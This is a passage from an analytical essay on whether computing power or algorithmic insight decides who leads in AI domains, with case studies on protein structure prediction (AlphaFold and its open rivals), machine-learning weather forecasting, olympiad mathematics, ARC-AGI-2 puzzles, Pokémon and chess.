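| All other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and their benefit grows with the computing budget. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress together might improve efficiency by a factor of 20. Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, gives a factor of about 32 over ten years. A group with a small budget may therefore have gained less from new algorithms than from cheaper chips, while the largest developers gained thousands of times more efficiency from the same published research.

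These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget in the calculation was 1.3 × 10²² operations. Researchers have also spent far more effort on learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with the same effort. The group still attributed most of the gain to these two changes when it varied the estimated difference between the curves by 25%, so the direction of the result seems more trustworthy than the factor of 352.

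It also means that growth in compute can look like progress in methods. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year and never changes its design. Its efficiency seems to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but there is no improvement relative to a transformer of the same design. For one modern type of transformer, Gundlach and colleagues calculate apparent progress of about 63% a year against the LSTM and none against an ordinary transformer.

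*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in which a method is useless without enough compute to exploit it. With A for the quality of the method, C for compute and E for the resulting capability, it is

E = min(A, C) × C

Suppose a laboratory has C = 1,000, a small group has C = 10, and a published discovery available to both raises A from 10 to 1,000. The laboratory's E rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, while the small group's E stays at 100 because it has too little compute to benefit. The gap between them therefore grows from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. Under the ordinary formula, E = A × C, it would have stayed at 100-fold.

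There is another explanation for Gundlach's result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, there may be better methods for small budgets that few people have looked for, and a small group might do well by working on problems that large laboratories neglect. If the earlier explanation is right, a small group is stuck until it gets more compute. The evidence so far is consistent with both explanations.

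### From shares of progress to winners

Even if computing power caused 88% of the progress in chess, the remaining 12% could decide a match between two programs on similar hardware. In Thompson and colleagues' data, chess programs typically lie about 180 Elo points above or below the trend line, and Go programs about 395. A Go program 395 points above the line should score about 91% against a program on the line with the same computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 246 points in Go, so the weaker program would need about 40 times as much to catch up. In chess, a 180-point advantage gives an expected score of 74%, and the weaker program would need between five and six times as much computing power to catch up.

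These comparisons include programs from different decades, so they exaggerate the differences between rivals at any one time. Developers working at the same time can usually use the same published methods.

The gap could last longer if leading companies stop sharing their improvements, which *Two AI Metrics Diverged* acknowledges could slow followers' progress substantially. In its model, smaller developers still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress spreads to everyone. That may be too late in a narrow domain, where a contest such as the match with Lee Sedol depends on how strong the program is on the day.

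## Protein structure and weather forecasting

A Go program can generate as many training games as its owner's chips allow, and the rules determine who won each one. Protein structure and weather forecasting rely on real-world measurements, which accumulate more slowly. A protein is a chain of small molecules (amino acids) that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment takes months or years. Weather data can be recorded only as the weather happens. Public bodies have spent decades collecting data in both domains and have made it available to everyone, so competitors differ mainly in their methods, chips and any private data.

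### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Groups predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences before the shapes are public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with experimental results. DeepMind won the 2018 round with its first AlphaFold. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, described "existential angst" among academics, who feared that the best research would move to industrial laboratories.

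AlphaFold 2 won the next round, CASP14 in 2020, by a wide margin. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best of 146 entries. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The error is

√((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

where each d is the distance between the predicted and true positions of one amino acid's central carbon atom, leaving out the worst 5%. For all atoms, including the side chains that stick out from the backbone, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. On CASP's ranking score, AlphaFold 2 had 244.0 and David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a later review.

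### Learning from scarce data

Experimenters had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins by then, but biologists knew billions of sequences. To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 lines up its sequence with those of related proteins from other organisms in a *multiple sequence alignment*. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably near each other.

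The network works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid, and the other has an entry for each pair of amino acids. A stack of 48 blocks refines both. AlphaFold 2 passes information from the sequences to the pairs in every block, whereas earlier networks did so only once.

Geometry limits what the table of pairs can contain. If amino acids A and B are 5 Å apart, and B and C are 6 Å apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. A final module gives each amino acid a position and an orientation. It treats the amino acids as separate pieces, so it can correct every part of the protein at once without keeping the chain joined. The network then takes its output as input and repeats the process, which is called *recycling*.

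DeepMind also added to its training data with *self-distillation*. It trained one network, used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences, and kept the predictions in which the network was most confident. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from those predictions. Like self-play, self-distillation uses compute to produce training data, but it has no equivalent of a game's rules to check the results, so a confident mistake can become a training example.

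Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many of them contributed to accuracy. The network uses two kinds of triangle update. Either alone gave accurate structures, but both together did better. Self-distillation improved accuracy considerably, and recycling improved it markedly with little extra training time. A final adjustment based on physics removed impossible bonds without improving accuracy. Averaging over repeated runs, which DeepMind had done at CASP14, added almost nothing and made predictions eight times slower. AlphaFold 2's lead therefore came from a collection of insights, which favours a team that can test many ideas in combination.

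The team also tested the effect of removing data. Removing BFD, a large public collection of protein families, lowered accuracy by 0.4 points out of 100, and removing MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, because either database could largely make up for the loss of the other. That is close to the 6.7 points Thompson and colleagues associate with a tenfold increase in computing power, although they were comparing different programs. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. It drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, and having more than about 100 adds little.

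### A small training run

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores (64 chips) for about a week, then fine-tuned it for about four days. Even at their full rated speed, the chips would have done about 87 petaflop/s-days of work, roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. DeepMind trained five final networks as well as the one that made the extra examples, but six runs of that size would still total less than a third of AlphaGo Zero's compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the price implied by the DeepNash estimate, each network would have cost about $34,000.

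This leaves out the experiments before the final run, which probably cost far more, and the salaries of a large team. Even so, hardware is a poor explanation for AlphaFold 2's lead, because many of the groups at CASP14 could have afforded 64 chips for 11 days if they had known what to train.

### How quickly others caught up

Baker's group published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. The group had worked from the outline that DeepMind presented at the CASP14 conference about seven months earlier. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* describes RoseTTAFold's network as having three tracks, for the sequence, the interactions between amino acids and the likely three-dimensional shape. RoseTTAFold approached but did not match AlphaFold 2's accuracy. A university group could therefore recover much of the insight from a talk, although this one was already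 the second-best in the world.

Matching AlphaFold 2 took longer and needed outside money. AlQuraishi, by then at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to build an open version of it. Understanding AI reports that drug companies supplied computing power worth millions of dollars because they did not want to depend on Google. In exchange, they got early access to the models and a say in research priorities.

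*OpenProteinSet* describes a version of OpenFold trained on 44 A100 GPUs. On 90 protein domains (parts that fold on their own) from the 2022 CASP round, it scored 73.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, and it matched or beat AlphaFold 2 on half of them. The replication was not fully independent, because the OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2's released network to predict the extra training structures. Training its own network to do this would have cost too much. The team also used experimental structures released up to December 2021, while AlphaFold 2 used only those released up to April 2018. Preparing the sequence alignments for such a training run takes millions of CPU-hours, but OpenFold has published its alignments, so other groups can skip this step.

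In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. They described the method but at first kept the trained network private. Scientists can now download it for some non-commercial purposes if DeepMind approves. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, has said the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial interests.

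The restriction did not hold others back for long. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 that November, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had its own version, Protenix, by early 2025. Boltz-1's developers estimated that AlphaFold 3 had needed about four times as much computing time as their model.

On PoseBusters, a public test of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of the molecules within 2 Å of their true position. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* says that Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, do about as well. Rebuilding the system from a published description took less than a year, as it had for the companies that copied AlphaGo Zero.

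### Who leads in 2026

DeepMind's lead on single proteins has largely disappeared because there is little left to improve. In the 2024 round, CASP16, groups predicted the overall fold of every target correctly, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls this part of the problem nearly solved. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) also see barely any room for improvement in the backbone.

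The organisers built the competition's 2026 round, CASP17, around harder problems on which deep learning has had less success. CASP (2026) describes antibodies bound to their targets as a major failure area for deep learning. Predictions of drug molecules bound to proteins often fall short of experimental accuracy, and the new methods were usually no better than classical ones for RNA and DNA.

A university and a public supercomputing centre report the best results so far from that round. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best structure. The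 team tuned it for Tianhe, one of the world's largest supercomputers, so it had substantial computing power. The article relies on the winners' own account and doesn't give the margins of victory.

The strongest claims come from outside the contest. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a system it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein–drug pairs least like the training data. On a difficult set of 334 antibody structures, it reports 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. The company ran these tests itself on a closed system, and it has a strong incentive to choose tests that favour that system. BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight* reports that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November, bringing its total to at least $7.7 billion,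 which very few competitors could match.

Open models have improved quickly too. In May Biohub (2026), a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. In July the company Aureka released OpenDDE, which it trained mostly on 400 GPUs. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) compares OpenDDE with other open models on 164 recently published antibody complexes.

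| Model | Builder | Binding sites predicted acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | Aureka | 66.4% |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub | 51.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | 50.0% |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold | 21.9% |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 16.7% |

Aureka chose the test and left out newer versions of some rivals, such as Boltz-2 and Protenix-v2. Aureka also claims in one part of its paper to match IsoDDE and describes a remaining gap in another. Even with generous allowance for this, a model that anyone can download probably came near the performance of IsoDDE, the closed leader, about five months after IsoDDE was announced.

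The paper argues that protein prediction is entering an "era of scaling", because models with larger training runs did better on antibodies. However, the models came from different groups, and the larger ones were mostly newer and had other improvements. OpenDDE's main component is three times as wide as AlphaFold 3's and takes about nine times as much compute to run, but Aureka also changed the design and the training data. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of scale from the effects of the other changes.

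Extra compute during prediction has a clearer limit. OpenDDE can generate many candidate structures and pick the one it ranks highest. On the 2026 antibody test, using the known answer to pick the best candidate would raise its success rate from 66.4% to 80.1%, and to nearly 90% with hundreds of attempts. Without the answer, extra attempts raised its share of high-quality picks only from about 35% to 38%. A Go program can search until it reaches positions where the rules decide the result, but a protein program has no such check, so it often generates a good structure without selecting it.

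### What private data add

Five drug companies have come close to a controlled test of the effect of data. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda started from OpenFold3, the open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, and continued its training on 20,167 of their own structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules. Each company kept its structures on its own computers, trained the model there, and shared only the changes to the network's settings. Apheris, a Berlin company, combined these changes into one model.

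The share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*. The best public model in the test scored about 11 points lower than the combined model. The combined model also beat every version tuned by a single company on its own data, and it was ready less than ten weeks after the first joint training run. Since the starting model and basic design stayed the same, most of the 16-point gain probably came from the data.

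The 1,056 test structures came from the same five companies, so the test favours a model trained on similar molecules. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the work has not yet been peer reviewed and that outside researchers can't freely test the model. The result is still plausible, because public data include few of the structures drug companies need. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the main public archive, holds more than 240,000 structures, but Apheris counts only about 10,600 that contain an approved or experimental drug.

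Companies have also become more guarded about their methods. Chai Discovery made Chai-1 available for anyone to download, but it now offers its latest model, Chai-3, to drug companies through partnerships. Its November announcement of one such partnership, with Roche, does not describe a method (Chai Discovery, 2026).

Of the two barriers, data should last longer. Rivals have twice rebuilt a version of AlphaFold within a year or two of learning how it worked, and OpenDDE suggests that they can get close to IsoDDE without being told how it works. But they can't reproduce a drug company's structures without paying to repeat the experiments. A new gap seems to be opening, but the organisations that benefit may be drug companies with modest AI teams, which can tune an open model on data that no AI laboratory holds.

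### Weather forecasting on one graphics processor

Conventional forecasters solve the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid, using some of the largest computers in the world. The usual standard is the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments run together. Machine-learning models instead learn from past weather, mostly from ECMWF's ERA5 archive. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, which ECMWF made by fitting a physical model to decades of readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and weather stations. The model fills in conditions where nobody took a measurement, so a network trained on ERA5 learns partly from measurements and partly from that model, which other people spent decades improving.

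In February 2022 Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, published a model that he had built alone. It treats the globe as a mesh of points that pass information to their neighbours, a design that DeepMind researchers had used a year earlier to simulate physical objects. The network f predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead:

X(t + 6 h) = f(X(t), X(t − 6 h))

Here X is the state of the atmosphere, described by six quantities at 13 heights on a one-degree grid, or about five million numbers. The model feeds each prediction back in to make the next, so a three-day forecast takes 12 steps. Small mistakes grow along the way, and *WeatherBench 2* (2023) explains that Keisler therefore trained the network on its total error over up to 12 steps. Training took about five and a half days on one A100 GPU.

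*Decomposing weather forecasting into advection and convection with neural networks* (2024) describes Keisler's model as comparable in skill to ECMWF's physical model. Keisler made the comparison on his coarse grid and started his forecasts from reanalysis data, which real-time forecasters do not have. His model could not have replaced ECMWF's, but it showed that the approach worked when the large companies had not yet published anything as good.

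Huawei and DeepMind followed within a year, and public institutions soon after.

| Model | Builder | Training hardware | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model (2022) | One researcher | 1 A100 for 5.5 days | 5.5 |
| Pangu-Weather (2022) | Huawei | 192 V100s for about 16 days, for each of four networks | About 12,300 |
| GraphCast (2022) | DeepMind | 32 TPU v4 chips for about four weeks | About 900 |
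| AIFS (2024) | ECMWF | 64 A100s for about a week | About 450 |
| GenCast (2024) | Google DeepMind | 32 TPU v5 chips for 5 days | 160 |

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both use a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, which has 16 times as many points as Keisler's. Huawei reported that Pangu-Weather had lower errors than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on every quantity the company tested. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that forecasts hundreds of variables ten days ahead in under a minute. DeepMind later reported that GraphCast beat ECMWF's forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and Pangu-Weather on 99% of the 252 measures for which Huawei had published results.

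By the manufacturers' ratings, Huawei used roughly six times as much computing power as DeepMind, but its model was weaker. DeepMind used well over a hundred times as much as Keisler and got a better and much more detailed forecast from a network of the same general type. The comparison with Keisler fits the view that, among competitors using similar methods, insight decides who is first and compute decides how strong the result becomes. Huawei's extra computing power did not make up for its network's different design.

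ECMWF had little reason to fear being left behind, since it owned the archive and could read the papers. Its model, AIFS, also passes information between the points of a mesh. ECMWF began running AIFS as an official forecast in February 2025 and reports improvements of up to 20% over its physical model on some measures. GenCast produces many possible forecasts instead of one, and DeepMind reports that it beat ECMWF's set of 50 forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. Universities can still take part. ArchesWeather, developed in 2024 at the French research institute Inria, took a few GPU-days to train, and the average of four copies had lower errors on a coarse grid than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast.

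It is harder to say who leads in weather forecasting than in protein structure prediction. Google researchers created WeatherBench 2, the best-known set of common tests. ECMWF runs several companies' models every day from its own starting data, and in 2025 it opened a live contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Both organisations also have competing models of their own. Rankings also depend on the measure used. *WeatherBench 2* notes that the average of 50 forecasts often scores very well, even though averaging blurs out storms whose position is uncertain and so produces an unrealistic forecast. A model trained to minimise its average error can gain in the same way, so a ranking by error alone may favour cautious forecasts over skilful ones.

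### Who paid for the data

The PDB's managers have used a round figure of about $100,000 for the cost of determining one structure. At that price, replacing the archive's 240,000 structures would cost $24 billion, mostly in public money. Six AlphaFold 2 training runs at $34,000 each cost about $200,000. By these rough figures, the archive cost on the order of 100,000 times as much as the final training. ERA5 has no comparable price because forecasters needed the observations anyway, but a single generation of weather satellites costs billions of dollars.

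A count of an organisation's own chips leaves out the data, trained models and computing that others provide. It would include Keisler's one GPU but not the 40 years of global observations and the supercomputer output he also used. For OpenFold, it would omit the network that DeepMind had trained and released. Small groups look remarkably efficient in such a comparison, partly because others have already paid for most of what they use.

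The shared archive explains why DeepMind and Baker's group could compete at all, and why DeepMind needed only 64 chips, but not why DeepMind won in 2020. AlphaFold 2 is a poor guide to the resources needed to lead in a science without such an archive, because an organisation would first have to spend years collecting one.

Access to the archive also matters after training. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI agents that write their own code to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it.

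Governments can therefore change who is able to compete without buying chips. The British government is paying for OpenBind, a project to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins and publish the results. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the project released an open model and 717 new structures in August 2026. The five drug companies had about 28 times as many structures to train on, so OpenBind would need to grow a great deal before public models could catch up.

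## General-purpose models in narrow domains

KataGo plays only Go, and AlphaFold 2 predicts only protein structures. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train very large language models and sell them for many uses, including writing, programming and mathematics. Only a few organisations can pay to train such models. If these models also outperform specialised ones, a university with a clever method for one domain could lose its lead to a company that never worked on that domain.

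A company that pays to train a general model can improve its results in many domains at once, whereas spending on specialised systems helps only in the domains the company chooses to fund.

### Mathematics, from olympiads to research problems

DeepMind's first strong results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, came from specialised systems. In July 2024 it tried two on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems, and AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, with the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marking the answers by the contest's rules. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get nine hours in total.

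At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators graded its answers and gave it 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general model, but three former medallists graded its answers instead of the IMO, so that score is a company claim. Gemini had some specialised help from DeepMind, which gave it a collection of worked solutions and tips on olympiad problems.

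These were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models can reliably automate a domain, provided their training data covers enough of the subject and the answers can be checked. Olympiad mathematics meets both conditions, with decades of published problems and solutions.

General models have since improved quickly on much harder problems. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A year later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.9%, or 34 of 41 private problems, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). In September 2026 QbitAI reported a score of 97.6%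 for GPT-6 Astra and said Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%.

The scores from 2025 and 2026 come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4, to fix errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the errors may have made the 2025 score too low. But even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the best model of 2025 had lost a point because of each one, its score would still have been below 50%, so most of the improvement must be real.

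One of the richest AI companies leads in this domain, and its method explains only part of its lead. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model in late 2024, and DeepSeek published a way to train similar models a few months later. In the study of 809 language models, compute accounted for most of the best model's performance on hard mathematics problems, though the data end in March 2025.

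Specialised systems have kept a place in formal proof. In April 2026, Harmonic, a start-up, led six systems with its Aristotle system on ArXivLean, a test of proofs in Lean (Doroshenko 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Aristotle scored only 17%, so a general model had plenty of room to overtake it.

### Geometry on ordinary processors

Geometry is the part of olympiad mathematics where a small budget can achieve the most. A geometry solver applies fixed rules, such as "if these two angles are equal, these four points lie on a circle", to a diagram until it proves the result or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, it needs an *auxiliary point* that isn't in the problem, such as the midpoint of a side. DeepMind's first AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, used a language model trained on about 100 million artificial problems to suggest such points.

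Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced that language model with a few hand-written rules. Their program, HAGeo, calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences. For example, if the midpoint of a segment happens to lie on a circle elsewhere, that midpoint is probably worth adding. The program chooses from these candidates over six rounds, runs the solver again and, if that fails, tries another selection. It tried up to 4,096 selections per problem on one 64-core machine with no graphics processor.

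The usual test is IMO-30, a set of 30 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2022.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Solver with no auxiliary points | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | 24 |
| Solver with random auxiliary points | 25 |
| HAGeo | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |
| TongGeometry | 30 |

DeepMind claimed that AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, but Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of the proofs. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand. Duan and colleagues call HAGeo's score of 28 gold-medal level, but the test contained only geometry problems, and a real olympiad also includes algebra, number theory and combinatorics.

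Random points did as well as a trained neural network, and much of this result came from good engineering. Duan and colleagues had also rewritten the solver, which ran about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could try many more constructions.

On 409 harder problems, choosing points at random solved 204 with 2,048 attempts per problem and 218 with 8,192, four times as many. HAGeo solved 263 with only 2,048. If each further quadrupling also added 14 solutions, random choice would need about 350 times as many attempts as HAGeo to match it. AlphaGeometry solved 177, with its search reduced to fit the same machine and time limit.

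Even with 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved only 2 of the 22 hardest problems. A general model can read the original question, but HAGeo needs each problem translated into its own formal language, and GPT-4o could translate fewer than 20% of the problems without human corrections.

Most of the researchers behind HAGeo work at Microsoft, but a university could easily have afforded the hardware they used.

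### ARC-AGI-2 and the price of a task

The ARC-AGI-2 test, which François Chollet's ARC Prize released in 2025, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

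| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | 2025 | 4% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | 2025 | 8% | – |
| NVARC, contest winner | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's system | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Johan Land's system, using three models | Early 2026 | 72.9% | $38.90 |
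| GPT-5.5 alone | April 2026 | 85% | – |

The two smallest systems did surprisingly well. CompressARC starts from random settings for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. The Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly revises its own answer. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that pre-training the model took a little over 48 hours on four H100 chips, which would cost about $500 at the price the Stratego researchers paid. Its score of 8% was the best for an open system at the time, and a small recursive network also held the earlier record of 5%.

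General models then moved far ahead. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had not built for puzzles, beat the winner of a contest with 1,455 teams. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the contestants, who had a strict computing limit and were tested on a fully private set of tasks. The commercial models were tested on a different set, which had passed through companies' servers and might have leaked. Chollet and colleagues also suspect that models benefit from having seen similar puzzles in training. Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole difference between 24% and 85%.

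NVARC still cost less per task than any commercial system with a known price. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, while high efficiency still needed new ideas. GPT-5.5's score three months later supports their view on accuracy. General models now lead on accuracy, but an organisation with a better idea may still be able to lead on cost.

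### Building on a rented model

Poetiq and Land built their systems with models they did not train. Poetiq's software prompts Gemini for a solution, checks it, returns the errors and prompts it again. This works well on ARC-AGI-2 because a proposed rule has to reproduce the example pairs, so the software can reject many wrong answers without having the correct one. The software raised Gemini's score by 23 points, at about 38 times the cost per task.

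Land combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes his result partly to differences in how the three models reason. His system cost $38.90 per task, so an individual could take the public lead on a test of 120 tasks for about $4,700, although the companies whose models he rented had paid to train them.

Both systems used an enormous amount of compute that someone else had bought, so these cases are weaker evidence for insight over compute than they appear. Land's method would have achieved little with the models of 2023. A group that rents a model also can't control its price or how long it stays available, and the owner can refuse to serve a competitor.

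Depending on one particular company is less of a problem. Poetiq reported similar accuracy when it replaced Gemini with Claude Opus 4.5, although each task then cost about $60. A group can also download an open model and keep it permanently, but it still relies on another organisation to pay for training the next one.

The owner of a model can also adopt an outsider's method. Chollet and colleagues expect companies to build general improvements of this kind into their own products. Land's lead lasted only a few months. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 alone had scored 12 points more than Land's combination of three older models. OpenAI may have used similar methods, or it may just have trained a better model.

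### Specialists at Pokémon

General models have done much worse in competitive Pokémon, where two players each choose a team of creatures and move at the same time. Each player has about nine options a turn, cannot see much of the opponent's team, and has to allow for chance. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference that attracted more than 100 teams.

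No top team in the battle contest relied on a language model. Of the 16 places in the final rounds, 13 went to teams that had extended the organisers' reinforcement-learning programs, one to another learning program, and two to FoulPlay, a search program. The organisers, mostly from universities, had trained their strongest programs on millions of human battles and 18 million artificial ones. The largest had 200 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model has. The best could compete with top human players but were not superhuman.

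Language models' scores on other tests were also poor predictors of their skill in Pokémon battles. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models on Pokémon and 49 standard tests, and the average correlation was only 0.45. Sixteen models is a small sample, but the result suggests that general ability doesn't carry over equally to every domain.

The contest's other half was a race to finish the opening part of *Pokémon Emerald*.

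| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | – | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winner | Language model, then reinforcement learning | 40 minutes |
| Average human | – | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry based only on a language model | Language model with supporting software | 1 hour 29 minutes |

Without supporting software, leading language models made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. They also lost time because the game kept running while they computed their next action. The entry that needed the fewest actions, 649, used a language model but finished fifth. Heatz finished first with 1,608 actions.

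Heatz needed a language model only at the beginning, to divide the game into smaller goals and write a simple program for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. A small group can use a rented model in this way to build a specialist system, then run that system without the rented model.

Newer general models are still much slower than the best human players at *Pokémon Blue*. *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026) timed them to the game's first badge. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest at 160,021 frames, about four times the human record of 40,435.

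### Chess, Go and poker

Language models remain far behind specialised programs at chess. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models in August 2025 by beating Grok 4, which lost its queen repeatedly. VnExpress's *ChatGPT defeats Grok 4 to win chess tournament for AI* gives ratings of 3,576 to 3,731 for the eight chess engines that played a separate event at the same time. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o3 was the only model tested that played better than the average Chess.com member, who is rated 611.

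*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of February 2026 without outside tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest at chess and almost never attempted an illegal move. The weakest models often made more than ten illegal attempts in a game, mostly after the opening, when they could no longer rely on familiar moves. A typical error was to leave the king in check. The main ratings compare the models only with one another. The researchers also matched the models against Stockfish at several skill levels to estimate roughly where they fall on a scale used for chess engines, but they warn that this estimate is less reliable for models stronger or weaker than all of those levels.

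The order was different in poker. Over 900,000 hands, GPT-5.2 beat every opponent, while Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall. None of the models played against a specialised poker program.

Chess results have improved since then, but not enough to rival the engines. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led 55 models on Epoch AI's chess puzzles with 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest. In Go, researchers still measure language models against KataGo. *TsuGO* (2026) uses it as a reference for 600 problems about whether groups of stones can survive, and *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds a test from 1,000 positions that KataGo has analysed.

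The basic design of language models explains only part of this weakness. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama language model that reached an estimated rating of 2,630 after training on chess, compared with about 1,750 for the general model GPT-3.5 Turbo. A rating of 2,630 is grandmaster level, but still about 1,000 points below the engines. A large laboratory could probably build a much better chess player, but it has little commercial reason to do so. A general model could also run Stockfish, but Stockfish's developers would then deserve the credit for its moves.

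### Why general models lead in some domains and not others

A fast simulator is the most obvious explanation, because it lets a small group produce all the training data it needs. This fits chess, Go, Pokémon battles, Stratego and Generals.io. It also explains why Chollet and colleagues' two conditions are not enough for a general model to lead. Chess meets both, since people have written about it for centuries and a computer can check every result, but a specialist can make even better use of the same rules.

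Other cases fit this pattern less well. General models overtook AlphaProof at the International Mathematical Olympiad, even though Lean can check a proof quickly. Specialised systems lead in protein structure prediction, although it has no fast simulator.

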